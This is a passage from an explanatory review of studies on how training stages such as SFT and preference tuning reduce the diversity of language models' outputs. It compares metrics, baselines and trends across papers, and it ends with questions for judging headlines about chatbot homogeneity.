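Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, also measured stories from WritingPrompts and used models from the Olmo family, but found that DPO had the largest effect. In the Olmo 3 results for the same collection, diversity fell by far the most between the base model and SFT in both lines.

Each model wrote 50 stories for each of 53 story ideas, all of which had drawn responses from at least 50 people. The sampling settings were temperature 1 and top-p 0.95. In five model families, the instruction-tuned model scored lower than its base model on every per-prompt diversity metric, including Vendi Scores computed from both word sequences and embeddings. The experiment also included the OLMo and OLMo 2 checkpoints between training stages.

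Differences in the SFT data may be part of the answer. Olmo 3's Think line learned from only two teachers, and its SFT may have reduced diversity more. But the stories also began differently. Base models often failed to write a story at all, so Peeperkorn and colleagues gave every model the first 20 tokens of a human story, with a different opening for each of the 50 samples. These openings keep the base model on task, so failed attempts add less to its diversity score. They also hide any narrowing in how the models would have begun on their own. If SFT narrows mainly the opening of a story, this design would leave much of its effect unmeasured.

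They also handled the prompt format more carefully, testing the instruction-tuned models with both the base model's completion prompt and a chat template. The loss appeared with both, and the template usually made it larger.

Khoriaty and colleagues' conditional-surprise measurements suggest that such choices matter a great deal. They also used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoints, but found the largest drop at SFT. Different training data is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement. Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model no template, supplied no openings, used mostly general instructions and applied another metric. Any of these differences could have changed how the stages ranked. To find out which, one could run both sets of prompts through the same checkpoints and score all the answers with both metrics.

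### Tokens and whole answers

In an earlier workshop paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models under controlled conditions and measured diversity after each training stage. They distinguished the diversity of token predictions from that of finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. The Olmo 3 study cites this paper as attributing the loss of diversity in creative tasks to reward-based training.

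Token entropy and variety of plot can rank models differently, as an invented example shows. One model chooses among eight equally likely plots at its first token and makes no further choices. Over 100 tokens, its entropy averages 0.03 bits per token. A second model always writes the same plot but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at 30 places, which gives an average of 0.3 bits. The second model's token entropy is ten times as high, but a reader would see eight stories from the first model and one from the second. If SFT removed the synonyms and preference tuning removed the plots, researchers measuring token entropy would trace the loss mainly to SFT, while researchers comparing plots would trace it to preference tuning, and neither group would have made a mistake.

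### Changing the data and the method in one experiment

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained their own models, which gave them more control over the data. They asked how well preference tuning on one kind of text carries over to another. For the diversity test, they trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B to summarize Reddit posts and tried to adapt it to news articles. They scored 16 summaries per prompt for 500 prompts, sampled at temperature 1.

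With the original Reddit data, embedding distance was 0.46 after SFT and 0.24 after DPO, a 48 percent loss. Preference tuning can therefore remove a lot of diversity when SFT has left a lot. With ORPO, which combines SFT and preference tuning in one stage, the distance was 0.32. But after SFT on a mixture of Reddit posts and news, it was only 0.31 without any preference tuning, so changing the SFT data lowered diversity about as much as using ORPO did.

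They also trained models on synthetic preferences, which they called pseudo-labels. A larger teacher model wrote a summary of each news article, and they labeled it as better than the original human one. After this training, the distance was 0.07 to 0.08 for methods that learn from a fixed set of answers, such as DPO. It was 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO, which learn from answers the model generates during training.

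Karouzos and colleagues conclude from performance across their tasks that the way a model is adapted matters more than the preference-tuning method, but their diversity scores support this less clearly. Replacing the Reddit data with pseudo-labels lowered DPO's diversity score by about 0.17. Replacing DPO with GRPO while keeping the pseudo-labels raised the score by about the same amount. The higher diversity did not reduce quality, since a model judge preferred GRPO's news summaries to the references 80 percent of the time and DPO's 79 percent of the time.

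A student model can copy its teacher's phrasing directly. About 10 percent of summaries from models trained on pseudo-labels opened with "The article discusses" and went on to say what the author argues or recommends. The same pattern appeared in 10.5 percent of the teacher's summaries but only about 0.2 percent of the human ones. The students learned it from data labelled as preferences, so a drop in diversity at the preference-tuning stage can also result from imitation.

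### What the theory predicts for a stage

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that even a perfectly trained model would often concentrate on few answers, because the objective's optimal solution does. One reason is that small differences in reward have a huge effect when β is low. Another is that when two answers earn equal rewards, the optimal solution keeps the ratio of their probabilities from the starting model, whatever β is, so a rare correct answer stays rare relative to a common one. Measurements before and after the RL stage can test this second prediction. Suppose an SFT model solves a problem by method A 60 percent of the time and by method B 4 percent of the time, and is otherwise wrong. If both methods earn the same reward and training removes all the errors, the theory predicts about 94 and 6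 percent, which is still 15 to 1. If B has almost vanished after RL, the optimal solution does not explain the extra loss, and the cause must be in the optimization process. The Olmo 3 checkpoints can't be used for this test, because their RL stage had no KL penalty.

The theory also covers DPO, which has the same best solution. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the example of two answers, one of which 80 percent of raters prefer. If both start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the best solution produces the preferred answer 99.9999 percent of the time. They blame the KL penalty, because β controls both how varied the outputs are and how close the model stays to its starting point. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to maximizing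 average reward and describes the KL penalty as counteracting it. The two accounts differ over which part of the objective to change, but both are consistent with the same formula. Real training can depart from the formula, as in Kirk and colleagues' PPO runs, where diversity fell as β rose.

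## Judging claims about finished commercial models

To attribute a loss of diversity to one training stage, researchers need checkpoints, and the companies behind the best-known chatbots don't release theirs. Most public claims that chatbots give everyone the same answers therefore concern finished models whose base versions outsiders cannot sample. Investigators can still measure three things:

- how similar one model's answers to the same prompt are
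- how similar different models' answers to the same prompt are
- how varied a model's answers are compared with an outside reference, such as people's answers or web pages

None of these isolates preference tuning. Suppose 85 percent of a chatbot's metaphors for time are rivers. Later training changed little if the base model would have used a river 80 percent of the time, but it caused most of the concentration if the base model would have used one only 20 percent of the time. The 85 percent figure alone can't distinguish these cases. Similarity between companies' models is ambiguous too, because the models may have learned from much the same web pages or from each other's outputs. Even a base model may be less varied than people are.

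### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models in *Artificial Hivemind* and described 25 in detail. They took 100 queries from Infinity-Chat, their collection of about 26,000 open-ended queries from real users. Each model answered every query 50 times at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. The team computed the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings, which is one minus the embedding distance.

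When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The team also tried temperature 2.0 with min-p, a sampling rule set here to drop any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one, and reported that 61.2 percent of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

Average similarity between models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a Qwen model from Alibaba and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Asked to describe iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, but they come from the same company.

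The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions and saw a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

They also found the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many models had written them, which averaged about eight. If every model had its own distinct style, the count would be one. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues calculate in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that it would be about 22 if nothing in the answers indicated which model wrote them. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what count to expect from 25 independent human writers.

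### How similar different ideas look

Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers. Most of these pairs answer different requests and so don't share a subject, which helps make 0.8 look extreme by comparison. The paper presents the range as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from the original answers of 43 of the models. They used pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs once by clustering the embeddings and once by having a language model label each answer's main idea. The median similarity was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with labeling. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

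An average of 0.71 between two companies' models is therefore about what different ideas on the same subject produce. But 61.2 percent is about two to three times the share of different-idea pairs that exceed 0.8, so an effect remains above this baseline. The ratio is rough because Jiang and colleagues give a percentage of pairs in their text, while the caption of the underlying chart refers to averages per prompt.

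Labelling the metaphors in each answer also gives a different picture of the time example. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river and 13.6 percent to a weaver. (Some answers offered several metaphors.) In 2,150 answers from the original study's models, the shares were 90.2 and 3.3 percent. The answers therefore had one dominant idea and many rare ones, which is arguably a stronger case of concentration than two main groups would be. But time was an unusually favourable choice, with the least variety within models among twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues fixed in advance.

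People might favour the river too, as it is a very old metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

### What a second model adds

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 recent models on 279 Infinity-Chat requests, with at least 30 valid answers from each model to each request. The average embedding distance was 0.101 between answers from the same model and 0.176 between answers from different models.

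The split of across-input distance in the section on comparing outputs also works for models answering the same prompt:

distance between models = average distance within a model + ½ × average squared distance between the models' mean answers

The last term is 0.075 here, so 57 percent of the distance between two models' answers is variation that a single model produces on its own. Still, a second answer from another model is, on average, about 74 percent farther from the first than a second answer from the same model.

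Qiu and colleagues summarize such comparisons with a normalized score:

N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

An N score of 1 means that answers from two different models are as similar as two answers from the same model. N is 0.905 for embeddings, the highest of the 25 metrics tested. It is 0.341 for BLEU, which measures shared phrases, and 0.115 for the type of opening line. The paper concludes that models say similar things in different words.

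The embedding score depends on the same undemanding baseline as before, because the random pairs come from all the prompts and have a distance of 0.895. With a reference of 0.30, the same two distances would give an N of 0.62. The ranking of the metrics therefore partly reflects how much each one responds to a change of subject.

The team also checked embeddings against the judgement of eight people, who rated 90 pairs of answers, some of which the team had edited to vary their form. Ratings of similarity in meaning correlated at 0.417 with whole-answer embedding similarity and at 0.606 with InfoMatch, a metric that searches one answer for a counterpart to each sentence of the other. Ratings of form did not correlate significantly with embedding similarity. One pair with an embedding similarity of 0.852 received 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 for form.

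### Comparing chatbots with web search

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured variety in factual claims instead of whole answers. They tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families. Each model received 200 prompts, such as requests for an essay, on each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. Another language model split the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million claims. The researchers then grouped claims that entailed each other and used each group's share of the claims to compute the effective number of different claims.

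Samples from more varied models miss more of the rare claims, so the team estimated what share of each model's full range its sample had captured. They then cut all the samples on a topic down to the lowest share that any model reached.

The comparison with the web used up to 40 Google results per topic. These pages scored 3,110 on average, while GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621. The web score is probably too low, because on many topics the pages covered too little of the web's range for a fully matched comparison.

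The percentage gap between two sources depends on which one is the baseline. Wright and colleagues report that the web pages were 18.7 percent more diverse than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 15.7 percent less diverse than the web pages. The University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), incorrectly states that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7 percent less varied information.

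The comparison is also between one model and many authors. Forty web pages may have forty writers, and a single writer asked for 200 essays on democracy would probably repeat many claims too. The result is relevant to what a society reads if everyone moves from search to the same chatbot, but it doesn't show that one chatbot answer contains fewer claims than one web page.

Claim counts include variety within an answer as well as between answers. A model that gives the same ten-claim answer every time has an effective number of claims of 10, while one that repeats the same fifty-claim answer scores 50, even though neither varies between answers. Adjusting for sample coverage does not change this. Invented facts can also raise the score, since a model that gives a different wrong date each time makes many different claims. Wright and colleagues say that factual accuracy and relevance should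 be considered alongside diversity.

Within these limits, the study found that giving a model search results raised its score by about 657, from an average of 940. Large models scored about 186 lower than medium-sized ones, and small models scored about 219 higher. The team suggests that larger models score lower because they memorize more, but small models' more frequent errors could also contribute to the difference.

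### Comparing a model with a population

Comparing a model with a human baseline raises a further problem, because people's answers can vary in two ways. Suppose half of 100 people always associate a word with red and the other half always with blue. In another group of 100, everyone picks red or blue at random each time. One answer per person gives about the same mixture in both groups, but only in the first group do people differ from one another. Sampling one model 100 times resembles sampling the second group.

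Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used existing human data to separate differences between people from variation in one person's answers. People had chosen a colour twice for each of 199 words. One person's two choices for a word tended to be closer together than the choices of different people, so there were real differences between individuals.

The researchers then simulated 150 people with each of several open models by changing the prompt or the temperature. For each word, their measure of differences between individuals is

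d = average over people of |own difference − population difference| / √2

where the own difference is the distance between one person's two colours, and the population difference is the average distance between different people's colours.

As printed, this formula gives both groups in the example above the same score. If red and blue are 40 units apart, the population difference is about 20 in both groups. Everyone's own difference is 0 in the first group, while in the second it is 0 for about half the people and 40 for the rest. The absolute difference between the population difference and a person's own difference is therefore about 20 for everyone, and d is about 14 for both groups. Averaging the own differences before subtracting would give about 14 for the first group and about 0 for the second. If the researchers computed the scores with the formula as printed, a low score may partly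 reflect less randomness rather than fewer differences between simulated people.

People scored 15.82, and no model came close. Preference-tuned models scored about 0.5 lower than their counterparts on average, a small difference compared with the gap between models and people. Murthy and colleagues planned to compare five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, but left two models out of this test because too many of their answers were invalid. The preference-tuned model started from its counterpart in only one of the three remaining pairs, so the average difference also includes the effects of other changes in training.

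In a second test, which did not use this formula, people and models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. The test then estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. Among people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Only a few models reached the human level, all of them without preference tuning, and preference tuning was again associated with lower scores.

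In the colour test, changing the prompt increased diversity more than raising the temperature did. Putting unrelated or scrambled sentences before the question increased diversity more than describing a person's age, job and home town. More varied answers in a simulated survey therefore need not represent more kinds of people.

### Why trends over time disagree

Wright and colleagues found that newer models made more varied claims in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains for Gemma 3 and GPT-5. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) covers 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and reaches an apparently opposite conclusion.

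Each model answered the 100 Infinity-Chat requests once. It also completed a psychological test called the Alternate Uses Task by listing unusual uses for ten everyday objects. Temperature and top-p were both 1.0. Patel and colleagues sorted the models into nine release periods and measured the embedding distance between answers from different companies' models. Between the first and last periods, this distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for the object uses and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the Infinity-Chat requests.

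Repeating the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each family gave a downward trend every time, which shows that the result doesn't depend on a few models. The repetitions didn't test how much the result would change with other prompts, which matters especially for a test with ten objects. The set of companies also changed from period to period.

Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. Distances within models changed significantly on 22 of the 25 metrics and fell on 17 of those. Distances between models changed significantly on 21 and rose on 14.

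| Study | What it compares | Prompts | Metric | Models | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | One model's claims about a topic | 155 topics, 200 wordings each | Effective number of claims | 27, released up to 2025 | More varied, except Qwen |
| Patel and colleagues | Different companies' answers to a prompt | 10 objects, 100 user requests | Embedding distance | 68, from 2023 to 2026 | More alike |
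| Qiu and colleagues, within models | One model's answers to a prompt | 279 user requests | 25 metrics | 15 open models, from 2024 to 2026 | Mostly more alike |
| Qiu and colleagues, between models | Different models' answers to a prompt | 279 user requests | 25 metrics | 15 open models, from 2024 to 2026 | Mostly less alike |

Some of these results are compatible. For example, each company's model could cover more facts about democracy than its predecessor while all the companies' models came to cover the same facts. Wright and colleagues would then find that diversity rose, while Patel and colleagues would find that it fell.

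The decline that Patel and colleagues report could occur without the models converging. By the formula above, the distance between models also falls if each model becomes more repetitive while their mean answers stay equally far apart. With one answer per prompt, the study cannot distinguish this repetition from convergence.

It is harder to reconcile Wright and colleagues, who found rising claim diversity, with Qiu and colleagues, who found falling distances between answers from the same model. The difference may come from the prompts. Two hundred wordings of a request may draw out facts that a model would not mention if it received one wording 200 times, and newer models may respond more closely to the wording. Answer length could also explain the difference. Longer answers can contain more claims, which raises the effective number of claims, but averaging over more sentences can lower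 embedding distance. A trend towards longer answers could therefore make models look more varied in one study and less varied in the other. Researchers could test this by applying both metrics to the same set of answers, matched for length.

The choice of metric also affects whether models appear to be growing more alike. In Qiu and colleagues' results, embedding distance between models fell by 10.0 percent, in agreement with Patel and colleagues, but InfoMatch distance rose by 9.6 percent. Newer models may give broadly similar answers that differ in their details. Length could also contribute, since the models' answers came to differ more in length, and the extra sentences in a longer answer often have no counterpart in a shorter one.

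The count of 14 rising metrics is a poor summary because it weights changes in closing lines and changes in meaning equally. The difference in closing lines rose by 169 percent, while the phrase overlap that BLEU measures barely changed. But the models became more alike in their use of lists, which people notice more readily than closing lines.

These trends don't isolate the effect of preference tuning, since newer models also differ in size, training data and other respects. Qiu and colleagues compared the training stages of two open models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. The embedding distance between the two models fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. This suggests that preference tuning can make different models' answers more alike, though part of the drop may again come from less variation within each model. Both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so competing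 companies' models might not converge in the same way.

### Questions to ask about a headline

1. What did the researchers compare? "Chatbots are becoming more alike" could refer to one model's repeated answers or to answers from different companies.
2. What would a varied result look like? A similarity of 0.8 means little without the score for different ideas on the same subject, or for people who answered the same prompts.
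3. Does the reference have one author or many? A fair test of one model against a crowd should also report how much one person repeats.
4. What is the percentage a percentage of? The raw scores allow a reader to check.
5. Could answer length explain the result? The direction of its effect depends on the metric.
6. Who chose the example, and when? A striking prompt that the researchers picked after seeing the answers may be the most extreme of many.
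7. Did anyone ask for variety? When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their metaphor prompts to encourage originality, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The effective number of ideas did not change significantly.
8. Can others repeat the test? Two of the 15 commercial models in that study had disappeared from their providers' services before the team finished a follow-up check.
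9. Does the headline blame RLHF or "alignment"? That claim needs the model from before preference tuning, sampled with the same prompts and settings.
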